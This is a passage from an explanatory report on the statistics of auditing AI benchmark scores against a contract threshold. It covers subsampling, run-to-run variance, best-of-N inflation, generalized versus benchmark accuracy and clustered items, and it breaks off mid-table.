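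Election officials use the same logic. Lago and colleagues write that risk-limiting audits sample voting records "while controlling the chance of confirming an incorrect reported outcome". In a typical audit, officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the machine count. They keep sampling until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough or they have counted every ballot by hand.

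Suppose 100,000 people vote and one of two candidates wins by 51% to 49%. At least 1,000 ballots would have to be recorded for the wrong candidate to erase that lead. If officials check about 300 random ballots and find no mistakes, they can rule this out at 95% confidence. That's only 0.3% of the ballots, while the auditor in the benchmark example has to check 78% of the credited answers. The auditor has to check so many because two mistakes are enough to change the benchmark result. Erasing the election lead would take mistakes on 1% of all the ballots, and a random sample of 300 would very likely include at least one of them.

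Paper ballots marked by voters give election auditors a record that doesn't depend on the counting machine, but a benchmark auditor often has only the supplier's own log. If the answers in that log are forged, re-grading them will reproduce the false score. The auditor therefore has to establish where the log came from before relying on the sampling calculation.

### Running only part of the benchmark

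The same mathematics applies when testers save money by giving the model only some of the items. Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, cite a cost of $9,337 for a single evaluation on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks. They treat a benchmark as a fixed list of outcomes, most of which the tester hasn't seen yet, and estimate the score on the whole list from a sample.

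For a simple random sample, the standard error is the usual one multiplied by the *finite-population correction*:

√(p(1 − p)/n) × √((N − n)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of items in the full benchmark, n is the number the testers use, and p is the share the model would get right on the full benchmark. When n equals N, the second part is zero because the testers have used every item and don't need to estimate p.

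If the model would get 181 of the 200 items right and the testers use 100 of them, the standard error is 2.9 percentage points before the correction and 2.1 after it. The 95% range is then about 4.1 points either way, too wide to tell whether the model would reach 180 on the full test. Testing half the items estimates the full score about as precisely as the full score estimates accuracy on an endless pool of questions, so this range is nearly the same as the one in the first calculation.

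On large benchmarks the correction hardly matters, and precision depends mainly on the number of items sampled rather than their share of the benchmark. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has about 12,000 questions. For a model that gets 90.5% right, a random sample of 500 questions, about 4% of the total, would give a range of about 2.5 points either way.

Researchers have tried to improve on this by choosing the items more carefully. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), by Ling, Lin and colleagues, reviews 119 papers on shortened benchmarks. On some well-known benchmarks, less than 20% of the items gave results close to the full score, but the review found no share that is safe for every benchmark. Simple random sampling often remains competitive with more complicated methods, especially when new models are very different from those used to choose the items. The full and short versions must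 also use the same prompts, settings and graders, or a difference between their scores could come from something other than the missing items.

Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, measured how much scores on random subsets of items differed from the full scores on 70 benchmarks. With a fifth of the items, the average error was 2.1 percentage points on text benchmarks and 3.7 on benchmarks for AI agents. With half the items, it was 1.1 and 1.8. Even an error of 1.1 points is enough to reverse a verdict that depends on one answer in 200, which is 0.5 points.

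A few of the random subsets gave much larger errors. AI models tend to succeed and fail on the same items, so a subset that happens to be easy raises nearly every model's score. This is worse for a threshold than for a ranking. If every model gains three points, the order may stay the same, but several models that should have failed will pass. *HoloCosm* (2026) adds that people usually choose one subset and reuse it for every model, so the error from an unlucky draw doesn't average out.

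Ling, Zhong and colleagues reduce this risk by drawing several random subsets, testing a few cheap models on them and keeping the subset that looks most representative. When the subsets contained a fifth of the items, this cut the average error on text benchmarks from 2.1 to 1.7 points. However, the chosen subset isn't a simple random sample, so an auditor can't use the formula above to calculate its margin of error.

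Wu and colleagues' method uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, draws questions with known probabilities, and then corrects for the uneven selection. In their experiments, it matched the precision of uniform random sampling with up to five times fewer questions. The method keeps a statistical guarantee, but the guarantee is approximate and relies on a large sample. A simple method that avoids the approximation gave a margin of error of ±157 percentage points after 1,200 questions, which is useless for a score between 0% and 100%.

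Even a precise estimate may not settle a close decision. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (Huang, 2026) used complete public results for AI agents to check how much of each benchmark was needed to reproduce its decision about which of two agents scored higher. It required error rates of at most 5% and allowed up to a quarter of the comparisons to remain undecided. For AppWorld, which tests agents that operate apps, 15% of the tasks were enough. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, needed 90%, and on the related SWE-bench Lite even 95% was too little. SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks when the question was whether one agent was at least five or ten points better, because a single task was then less likely to decide the answer.

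Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, found something similar on MMLU-Pro. When two models' full scores differed by two points, no method of choosing ten questions ranked them correctly more than 65% of the time. With 500 randomly chosen questions, the ranking was right more than 90% of the time.

All of these methods estimate the score on the benchmark's own items. *CELEUS* (2026) includes a separate margin of error for generalizing from those items to a wider population, which depends on the length of the full benchmark, not on how many items the testers used. For a benchmark of 200 items drawn at random from that population, this margin would be ±9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

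A short test is most useful when the result is likely to be clear. If a model gets 60 of 100 random items right, it can't reach the pass mark of 180 out of 200 even if it gets all the others right, so the testers can stop. If it gets 91 right, they should run the other 100. The parties could also agree to use a particular set of 100 items as the whole test, with a pass mark of 90. The rule is then deterministic again, because nobody has to estimate the model's score on the remaining items.

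## Whether the same test would give the same result again

A buyer might worry that a model with 181 correct answers was just lucky. To guard against this, the contract could require an average score of 90% over repeated runs of the same 200 items. This average is the model's benchmark accuracy, and an auditor has to estimate it from a finite number of runs.

More exactly, every item *i* has a probability pᵢ that the configuration gets it right on one attempt. Benchmark accuracy is the mean of these probabilities over the n items:

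(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

An item's probability of being answered correctly is 1 if the model always gets it right and 0.5 if the model gets it right half the time. The items don't need to be typical of any larger set of questions, because every run uses the same ones.

### Why scores change between runs

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible token a probability, and the software normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick can lead to a different answer.

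At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the most probable token. Answers still vary because computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an extreme example. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Providers process requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size affects the order of the additions, so an answer can depend on how busy the server is.

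Thinking Machines asked a Qwen model to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the company changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions, all 1,000 answers were the same. In a separate test, the change increased processing time from 26 to 42 seconds.

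Small differences like this can determine whether an agent succeeds. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model's reasoning was the same for 93 tokens. Then one run searched one file while the other searched a directory, and only the run that searched the directory produced a working repair.

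Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. One of their agents solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero. A tester who chooses zero to get repeatable results may measure a worse system than customers will use, and the results still won't be fully repeatable.

Some of the variation comes from outside the model. An agent's tools may time out or return something different. Even a program that checks answers can be inconsistent. On the programming site that Zhou and colleagues used, about 7% of attempts failed by exceeding a time limit, and the same code can meet the limit on one submission and exceed it on the next. LiveMCPBench's AI grader writes new marking criteria every time, so it may judge the same work by different standards in different runs. But on *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that also uses AI graders, most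 of the variation (60%) came from whether the agent completed the task.

### Random variation or a different system

Sometimes a score changes because the provider has changed the system. For example, the provider might save money by storing the model's numbers less precisely, which is called quantization. The changed system is a new configuration with its own benchmark accuracy, so averaging runs from before and after the change would not estimate either version's accuracy.

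What counts as a change isn't always obvious. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, one model's score had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the combinations. These are 12 different configurations if a contract specifies the hardware, but if it covers whatever hardware the provider uses, the differences are random variation within one configuration. The contract therefore has to specify what may vary when someone repeats the test.

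An auditor can check whether a system has changed by comparing its results item by item, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) do in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*. If the system has not changed, an item is as likely to switch from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so the switches should behave like coin flips.

Suppose a model's score falls from 181 in March to 171 in June. If 14 items switched from right to wrong and only four switched the other way, chance would produce a split at least this bad about 1.5% of the time, which is fairly strong evidence of a change. If 25 items had switched to wrong and 15 to right, the score would still have dropped by ten, but chance would produce a split at least that bad about 8% of the time. With more items, this comparison can detect much smaller changes. Kübler and colleagues found that quantizing parts of a Llama model lowered its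 accuracy by 0.79 percentage points over several benchmarks, and chance would produce a result like this less than once in 50,000 tries.

### How much the score should vary

If an attempt at an item scores 1 when it's right and 0 when it's wrong, the variance of the score is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gets the item right. The variance is highest, at 0.25, when the model gets the item right half the time, and zero when the model always or never gets it right.

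The variances of independent attempts add up. Over K runs, the total number of correct answers therefore has a variance of K times the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the items. Dividing that total by nK gives the average score, and dividing a quantity by nK divides its variance by n²K². The result is:

variance of the average score = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / (K n²)

For example, suppose a model always gets 170 of the 200 items right, never gets 10 of them right, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. Its expected score is 170 + 20 × 0.5 = 180 items, or 90%. Only the last 20 items vary, so the variance of the score is 20 × 0.25 = 5, and the standard deviation for a single run is √5 ≈ 2.2 items, or 1.1 percentage points.

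The usual standard error for a score of 90% on 200 items is 2.1 points, almost twice as large. With p̄ for the average of the probabilities, that formula has n p̄(1 − p̄) where the rerun formula has the sum, and the two are related like this:

n p̄(1 − p̄) = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²

In the example, this is 18 = 5 + 13. The 13 comes from some items being harder for the model than others. It would matter if the next test used different items, because more of them might be hard. Here every test uses the same items, so only the 5 matters.

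### Why one run isn't enough

The auditor can't calculate the variance of 5 from a single run. Suppose a log has 180 right answers and 20 wrong ones. These could come from the model in the example, from a model that gets the same 180 items right every time, or from one that has a 90% chance of getting each item right. The standard deviation of a run would be 1.1 points for the first model, zero for the second and 2.1 for the third. With only one run, the auditor can at best use the usual standard error as a rough upper limit on the standard deviation.

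With two runs, the auditor can estimate the sum without bias by halving the number of items whose result changed. In the example, about 10 of the 20 variable items would change, giving an estimate of about 5, which is the correct value. With K runs, the auditor can calculate the share of correct attempts on each item, multiply that share by one minus the share and by K/(K − 1), and add up the results. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs were enough for a useful estimate of how much of the variation came from reruns.

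If a configuration is perfectly repeatable, each item's probability of a correct answer is 0 or 1, and a single run gives the benchmark accuracy exactly. Counting correct answers would then be enough, even for a rule about the average over repeated runs. But the auditor first has to know that the configuration is repeatable, perhaps from an engineering guarantee such as running software like Thinking Machines' on fixed hardware. Two identical runs are weaker evidence. If none of the 200 items changed between them, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that a run's standard deviation is at most about 0.6 points.

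The formula also assumes that attempts are independent. If a provider stores an answer and returns it again, the model will look more consistent than it is. If a search tool breaks down for an hour, many items will fail together, and scores will vary more than the formula predicts. Something like this may have happened on LiveMCPBench, where Vaghasiya and colleagues found a standard deviation of 5.4 points over 23 runs. With 95 independent tasks and an average score of 69.4%, the standard deviation should be at most 4.7 points, and less if some tasks are easier than others. Chance could explain the excess, but an auditor who saw this should rely on the variation between whole runs instead of the formula.

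### How much scores vary in practice

Some of the best evidence comes from tests that repeated the same configuration many times. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-language models, is also useful. The models' developers ran every benchmark three times, changing only the random seed, and the table gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Source | What the testers repeated | Standard deviation |
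|---|---|---|
| *Jais 3* | Many benchmarks, three runs each | Under 1 point for almost 90% of results, up to 4.2 on one benchmark |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 12 coding-agent set-ups on 500 tasks, ten runs each | 0.7 to 1.8 points |
| Yuan and colleagues | Four models on 500 maths problems, 12 hardware settings | 0.8 to 1.6 points |
| *HEPToolBench 1.2* | Ten set-ups on 28 physics software tasks, five runs each | 0.94 tasks on average, or 3.4 points |
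| Vaghasiya and colleagues | One set-up on 95 tool-use tasks, 23 runs | 5.4 points |

Larger benchmarks generally give steadier scores, as the formula predicts. On the largest benchmarks in *Jais 3*, the standard deviation averaged 0.2 points or less. Results for coding agents also fit the theory. One agent solved 63.5% of the 500 tasks on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, half the usual standard error of 2.2 points.

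A standard deviation of one or two points can easily hide the difference between two systems. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if the standard deviation is 1.5 points, testers need about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference, and 36 for a one-point difference. Comparing one agent with a fixed threshold takes about half as many runs, because the threshold doesn't vary.

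Better models are sometimes more consistent, but not always. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested how well agents find the causes of software failures. The same agent scored 62%, 69% and 76% in three runs with a weaker model, but between 86.7% and 87.8% in every run with a stronger one. This makes sense because a model that gets nearly everything right has few items left on which its results can vary.

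### Princeton's study of agent reliability

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. The agents attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it.

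The researchers measured what they call outcome consistency. If p̂ is the share of successful attempts at a task, the task's consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The overall figure, C, is the average over tasks.

The researchers found that consistency remained low in all the models, and that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their attempts differ more. They also found only small improvements over time in overall reliability, which also includes properties such as whether an agent can handle a reworded request.

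Their measure is useful to an auditor because (2p̂ − 1)² equals 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂). With the correction for a limited number of runs, the standard deviation of a single run's score is therefore about:

√( K/(K − 1) × (1 − C) / (4n) )

If an agent had a consistency of 0.7 over five runs, its score would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 points on the 165 GAIA tasks and 6 points on the 26 τ-bench tasks. A threshold on τ-bench would therefore be very sensitive to chance.

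This conversion doesn't work for some of the project's earlier figures. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a newsletter article on the first version of the study, gave consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but readers later found a mistake in the published formula. The older formula, in Princeton University's *Methodology*, scores a task 1 if all five attempts agree and 0 otherwise. If the early figures came from that formula, they are the share of tasks on which an agent got the same result in all five attempts.

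### Choosing the best of several runs

The model in the example has a benchmark accuracy of exactly 90%. A single run reaches 180 if the model gets at least 10 of the 20 variable items right, which happens about 59% of the time. The chance is higher than 50% because a score of exactly 180 also passes.

If the developer may run the test three times and submit the best result, the chance of passing is 1 − 0.41³, or about 93%. Allowing retries would also help a model that should fail. Suppose another model always gets 168 items right and has the same 20 variable items, so its benchmark accuracy is 89%. It would pass a single run 25% of the time, but the best of three runs would pass 58% of the time, and the best of ten would pass 94% of the time.

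The best score can also hide how unreliable a system is. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes a task on which Claude Opus and Qwen models both had a best score of 0.80, but Qwen's scores varied so much that its best was not reproducible.

"Three runs" could mean several things in a contract, some of which have little to do with benchmark accuracy. The table shows the expected results for the model with 90% benchmark accuracy.

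| How the contract combines three runs | Expected result out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Average of the three scores | 180 |
| Highest of the three scores | About 182 |
| An item counts if any attempt is right | 187.5 |
| An item counts only if all three attempts are right | 172.5 |

The third method adds 3.75 percentage points in this example, but it added far more on *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of planning and scheduling problems. Counting a task there as solved if any of three attempts succeeded raised an agent's score by 15 to 19 points. Taking each item's most common answer, as with the consensus scores in METR's template, can also change the result. Any of these methods may be sensible for a system that will be used that way, but only the average of the scores estimates the accuracy of single attempts on the benchmark.

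### What ten runs achieve

If the testers run the example model ten times and average the scores, the standard deviation falls from 1.1 points for a single run to 0.35 for the average, and a 95% confidence interval extends about 0.7 points either side of it.

Averaging ten runs would reduce the 89% model's chance of passing from 25% to about 0.3%. But the 90% model would still pass only about 53% of the time, because its true benchmark accuracy is exactly at the threshold and the average is about as likely to fall below it as above it. More runs help only when a model's true accuracy is some distance from the threshold.

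The testers should decide on the number of runs before they start. Suppose a developer runs the 90% model up to three times, stopping as soon as the average score reaches 90%. The model would pass about 75% of the time, compared with 55% if the developer always had to average three runs. Stopping early raises the pass rate even though every score counts towards the average, unlike when the developer submits only the best run.

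An auditor who has to verify benchmark accuracy should therefore require the following in writing before the first run:

- the number of runs, and the rule that the result is the average of all of them
- the exact configuration, including what may vary between runs, such as the hardware or the load on the server
- the dates of the runs, with stored answers switched off so that every attempt is a new one
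- what happens to a run that crashes, so that nobody can call a bad run a technical failure
- a log of every run, with the result for each item

The last requirement lets the auditor calculate how uncertain the average is. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) similarly recommends that evaluators report how much the results vary on each task, since two systems with the same average may fail in very different ways. If a model always fails the same 20 items, the buyer can find out what those items have in common and avoid using the model for that kind of work. This is much harder if the model fails a different 20 every time.

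No single number of runs suits every contract. On its engineering blog, the jobs website Indeed suggests starting with three or five. For the example model, the standard deviation of the average would be 0.65 points with three runs and 0.5 with five, so five would be plenty if the model scored around 95%. If it scored 90.5%, the threshold would still be inside the confidence interval after ten runs, and about 20 would be needed to put it outside.

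## Accuracy on other questions of the same kind

Repeated runs protect a buyer against a lucky run, but they don't help if the 200 items happen to suit the model, because the same items will suit it just as well next time. A hospital group that buys software for summarizing patient records will use it on records outside the benchmark, so it may want a contract that requires 90% accuracy on records like those in the benchmark.

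A requirement that covers other questions of the same kind is about generalized accuracy, the average chance of a right answer over the whole population of such questions. An auditor who knew this chance exactly for each of the benchmark's 200 questions would still have to estimate it for the rest of the population.

To do that, the auditor usually assumes that the 200 items are random draws from the population.

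### From Miller's error bars to NIST's two accuracies

Miller bases a statistical method on the assumption that benchmark questions are random draws, which lets an evaluator use them to study a model's underlying skill. In an invented example, one model scores 2.5 points higher than another on a maths benchmark but about three points lower on each of two others, so it looks worse overall. Once Miller adds error bars, only the maths difference is too large to attribute to chance.

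NIST's February 2026 report made the assumption optional. In it, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues ask evaluators to say whether they are estimating benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, because NIST found that many published analyses leave this unclear or miscalculate the uncertainty. The team tested 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages).

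NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, compares three ways to calculate an interval:

- The *simple average* divides the standard deviation of the item scores by the square root of the number of items. Its intervals are valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy.
- A second method uses repeated attempts at each item to separate chance in the model's answers from differences between items. It gives valid intervals for either quantity.
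- A *generalized linear mixed model* estimates an ability for each AI model and a difficulty for each item, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a distribution. It gave the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but the extra precision depends on extra assumptions. (Item response models, which the next section covers, are close relatives.)

The three methods produced similar estimates but differed in how much the evaluators could conclude from those estimates. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

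For example, suppose two perfectly repeatable models take the 200-item test. Model A gets 181 right and model B gets 173, so A's benchmark accuracy is four points higher, with no uncertainty at all. But A got 20 items right that B missed, and B got 12 right that A missed. If the items are random draws, the standard error of the difference on the whole population is:

√(20 + 12 − 8²/200) / 200 ≈ 0.028

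The 95% interval for A's lead therefore runs from about −1.5 to 9.5 points, so B might well be better on other questions of the same kind. An auditor could truthfully report that A is better on this benchmark and that it is unknown which is better on questions of this kind in general.

### What more runs can and can't do

Miller splits the variance of a score into a part that comes from differences between items and a part that comes from the model's inconsistency on each item. With n items and K runs:

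variance = (between-item variance + within-item variance / K) / n

For the example model in the last section, which gets 20 of the items right half the time and never varies on the rest, the between-item variance is 13/200 = 0.065 and the within-item variance is 5/200 = 0.025. This gives the following standard errors, in percentage points:

| Runs of the same 200 items | For benchmark accuracy | For generalized accuracy |
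|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 1.8 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.8 |

Ten runs remove most of the uncertainty about accuracy on the benchmark itself, but they hardly reduce the uncertainty about accuracy on other questions of the same kind. To get the standard error for the latter well below 1.8 points, the testers need more items. A single run of 800 items would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

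Repeated runs reduce the variance more when the model answers less consistently. In one of Miller's examples, the chance of a right answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the items. Running each item twice then reduces the variance by a third. Unlimited runs would reduce it by two thirds, compared with 28% for the model above.

NIST's study shows that benchmarks with the same average score can differ in how much results vary between questions and between repeated runs. A set of models scored about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about simple tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. On the penguin problems, the models answered each question more consistently across runs, but their scores varied more from one question to another. Someone who wants to know how models do on new penguin problems should therefore spend money on writing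 more of them, while repeated runs would be more useful for Formal Fallacies.

Miller shows that lowering the temperature can turn inconsistency in a model's answers to the same item into differences between items. Suppose a model answers some true/false items correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it would always get the first group right and the second group wrong. Its answers would look more stable, but its score would depend more heavily on which questions are in the test.

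### The interval for 181 correct answers

The Wilson interval for a score of 181 out of 200, or 90.5%, runs from 85.6% to 93.8%. It contains every value of the true accuracy that is within 1.96 standard errors of the score, with the standard error calculated from that value. If the true accuracy were 85.6%, scores on random sets of 200 items would have a standard error of 2.5 points, and 90.5% would be 1.96 standard errors above the true accuracy. If it were 93.8%, the standard error would be 1.7 points, and 90.5% would be 1.96 standard errors below.

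The simple formula uses the same standard error, 2.1 points, in both directions. Wilson's method accounts for scores varying less near 100%, so its range extends further down than up. The centre of this range is 89.7%, the score the model would have if the testers added about two right answers and two wrong ones to the log.

The contract's 90% threshold is inside the interval, so we can't tell from this log whether the model meets a requirement about accuracy on other questions of the same kind. If the score stayed at 90.5%, the testers would need about 14,000 items for the interval to exclude 90%.

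Few specialist benchmarks are close to that size, because good items are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, a benchmark of 510 legal contracts that cost an estimated $2 million to annotate. FrontierMath has about 300 problems in 23 categories, and some categories have fewer than three problems. On a tool-use test with 20 questions, the simple formula gave some models intervals that extended outside the 0% to 100% range.

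Bowyer and colleagues recommend a *Bayesian* interval as an alternative to the Wilson interval. A Bayesian method starts with a probability for each possible accuracy and updates those probabilities using the results. If every accuracy is equally likely at the start, the 95% range for 181 out of 200 is almost identical to Wilson's. In their simulations, the bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results thousands of times, did about as badly as the simple formula on small tests.

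Even a well-known benchmark can be too small to support the decisions people base on it. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and the three highest scores in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%. As an estimate of accuracy on other questions of the same kind, each score has a margin of error of about three points either way. A contract that required 95% would pass the first two models and fail the third, but the scores are almost no evidence that the third is worse at graduate-level science.

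### Questions that come in groups

These intervals assume that the items are independent, which is often false. A reading test may have five questions about each passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong.

Suppose the 200 items are 40 groups of five, and the correlation between the model's results on two items in the same group is 0.3. The variance of the score is then larger by a factor that survey statisticians call the *design effect*. With m items in each group and a correlation of ρ, it is:

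1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2

The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor, which raises it from 2.1 to 3.1 points. The 200 items provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. For 91 items with the same score, the Wilson interval runs from about 83% to 95%.

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic. Using real results from Anthropic models, Miller found that the correct standard error on MGSM, a set of 250 maths problems each in ten languages, was 1.88 times the usual one. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of the same problem. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, it was three times the usual one, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

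Small correlations can also raise the standard error noticeably if the groups are large. If ten people each wrote 20 of the items and the correlation between items by the same writer were only 0.05, the standard error would rise to 2.9 points.

Miller's remedy is a formula that estimates the effect of the groups from the results. Bowyer and colleagues tested it on simulated benchmarks with five questions per group and found that its intervals were still too narrow when there were few groups. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups had the right coverage at every size they tried. The simulation favoured that method because it generated the data from the model the method assumed. When they gave the method a less suitable starting assumption, it generally still did at least as well as the simple formula.

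Grouping doesn't always make the interval wider. Hirschauer, Grüner and colleagues (2020), in *Can p-values be meaningfully interpreted without random sampling?*, distinguish two sampling methods that look alike in the data. In *cluster sampling*, the researcher picks some groups at random and studies units within them, as when a survey covers ten of a country's 50 provinces. In *stratified sampling*, the researcher takes units from every group. Differences between provinces add to the error only in a cluster sample, because the survey might have picked richer provinces.

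The standard error for the same 181 correct answers therefore depends on what the 40 groups represent. If they are passages that stand for many other passages, the standard error is 3.1 points. If they are the 40 medical conditions that a clinic treats, with five random questions about each, it is 1.7 points, because the clinic treats no other conditions. The usual formula gives 2.1 points, which is wrong in both cases. The log doesn't show which case applies, so the auditor has to know what the buyer wants to use the model for.

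### Nobody drew the questions at random

All of these calculations assume that the questions were sampled at random, but most benchmarks aren't built that way. Their creators collected exam papers, hired experts or copied problems from a website, then removed the questions that seemed bad. They had no list of all possible questions to sample from.

Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, attack this practice in criminology. In one of their examples, the staff of a shelter for victims of domestic violence want to know how many current residents would like a restraining order. They can ask everyone and count. If a researcher then adds a standard error, it has to refer to some larger group, perhaps all the residents that similar social processes could have produced. But nobody has sampled those people or could even list them. Berk and Freedman write that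 "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary," and this population is imaginary because it is defined only as whatever the data would be a random sample of.

Their objection is partly practical, because assuming an imaginary sampling process hides dependence between cases. They simulate a probation officer who is more likely to cite someone for a violation after citing the previous person. With 17 citations in 100 cases, the usual formula gives a standard error of 3.8 percentage points, but the correct figure is 5.8. If the officer instead looks back at one of the last four cases, the correct figure is 6.2, even though the correlation between neighbouring cases is only about 0.12, which few researchers would notice.

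AI graders can behave like this officer. *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges* (2026) models each verdict as dependent on earlier ones when an AI judge marks several answers in one batch. In a check on 100 new batches, the measured dependence was within the predicted 95% range in 34 of 36 cases. An auditor who treats 200 marks from such a grader as independent could make the same mistake as the criminologist.

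A related debate concerns datasets that contain every unit there is, which Berk, Western and Weiss (1995) call *apparent populations*. Hirschauer and colleagues mention a study of education and birth rates in all United Nations member states. They see no place for inference there, because no unobserved member states exist. To justify a standard error, a statistician would have to imagine that the real world is one random draw from many possible worlds.

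Western and Jackman (1994), in *Bayesian Inference for Comparative Research*, agree that methods based on repeated sampling don't suit such data, and propose Bayesian ones. In these methods, probability describes what someone should believe, so nobody has to imagine drawing the countries again. But a benchmark auditor who uses results on 200 questions to form beliefs about other questions still needs a reason to think that the others are similar.

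Unlike with the list of UN members, people can write more questions for a benchmark. A claim about "questions like these" may be vague, but it may still refer to something real, and people can sometimes check it.

Deming would probably have asked whether there is a *frame*, a list of identifiable units from which any or all could be picked. If a medical board keeps a bank of 5,000 questions and the benchmark is a random 200 of them, the average score over the bank is an enumerative question, which a test of all 5,000 would settle. Statistical theory can give a margin of error for the estimate from the 200. If experts chose the 200 questions instead, the benchmark is what Deming called a judgment sample. He thought an estimate from such a sample was worth no more than the reputation of the person who signed the report, because the limits on its error come only from that person's judgment.

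Accuracy on questions that people will ask in future is an analytic question, and no frame exists for it. Deming held that no statistical method can extrapolate beyond the conditions tested, and that doing so requires knowledge of the subject. Two years of tests on trains carrying iron ore showed little relation between the number of loaded cars in a train and the average load per car. The railway used this result for planning because its engineers and accountants were confident that the next year would be similar, which the statistics could not have shown.

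### When the population is real enough

There are several ways to defend an interval for generalized accuracy against this objection, but each works only under certain conditions.

One reply is that the items need only be *exchangeable* with the unseen ones, not randomly drawn. This means that someone who knew how all the items were made and chosen, but hadn't seen any results, would have no reason to expect the model to do better on one set than on the other. If a team writes 400 questions and randomly picks 200 for the benchmark, the two halves are exchangeable at that point.

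The published and unpublished halves of a benchmark stop being exchangeable if a developer trains a model on the published half. Selection can also break exchangeability. Some benchmark makers keep the questions that best separate strong systems from weak ones. This helps with comparisons, but a model's score on those questions is a poor guide to its score on the discarded ones.

A stronger reply is to create the population with a written procedure for generating items. For example, the contract could list 1,200 drugs and six forms of question about each, and require the auditor to draw 200 of the 7,200 possible items at random. The population is then as real as the bank of exam questions, and because the draw is random, the Wilson interval has its intended meaning. However, the claim covers only those 7,200 items. If doctors ask about drug interactions and none of the six forms covers them,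 the interval does not show how well the model will answer those questions.

Procedures that rely on human writers are harder to repeat. NIST found that the difficulty labels given by the writers of GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the 22 models. A second team told to "write questions of similar difficulty" could therefore follow the instruction faithfully and still produce a test that is much easier or harder for AI systems.

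The most convincing reply is to write new items and test the model on them. Berk and Freedman likewise recommend repeating a study instead of asking what would happen in principle if someone repeated it. If a model got 181 of the original 200 items right, and 200 new items come from the same population, its new score should be between about 170 and 192 in 95% of cases. This range is wider than the confidence interval because chance affects both scores. A new score of 165 would be good evidence that the old items were easier for this model, either because it had seen them in training or because the writers of the new items did something different.

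One score inside the range is only weak evidence that the two sets are equivalent. If the model's accuracy on the new kind of item were three percentage points lower, a test of 200 new items would detect the difference only about one time in six. If the new items were properly drawn at random, it's better for the auditor to calculate the interval from them alone.

Keeping the new items secret prevents developers from training on them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that in July 2026 NIST announced a programme that tests models on datasets developers can't see. Researchers and other experts may contribute the datasets. Secrecy addresses memorization but not sampling, since neither the experts who volunteer datasets nor their questions are randomly sampled from a defined population.

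### Which parts of the test could have been different

A test score may depend on the grader and the wording of the prompt as well as on the questions. *Generalizability theory*, which comes from educational testing, treats each of these as a *facet* of the measurement. A facet is *fixed* if the claim is only about the version used in the test, and *random* if that version represents others that could equally well have been used.

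The intended claim determines which facets are random. The table uses the model with an expected score of 90% and assumes its score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across suitable graders and 2 points across sensible prompts. The last column gives the standard error, in percentage points, for a single run with one grader and one prompt, if the errors from these sources simply add.

| The contract requires 90% on | Items | Grader | Prompt | Standard error |
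|---|---|---|---|---|
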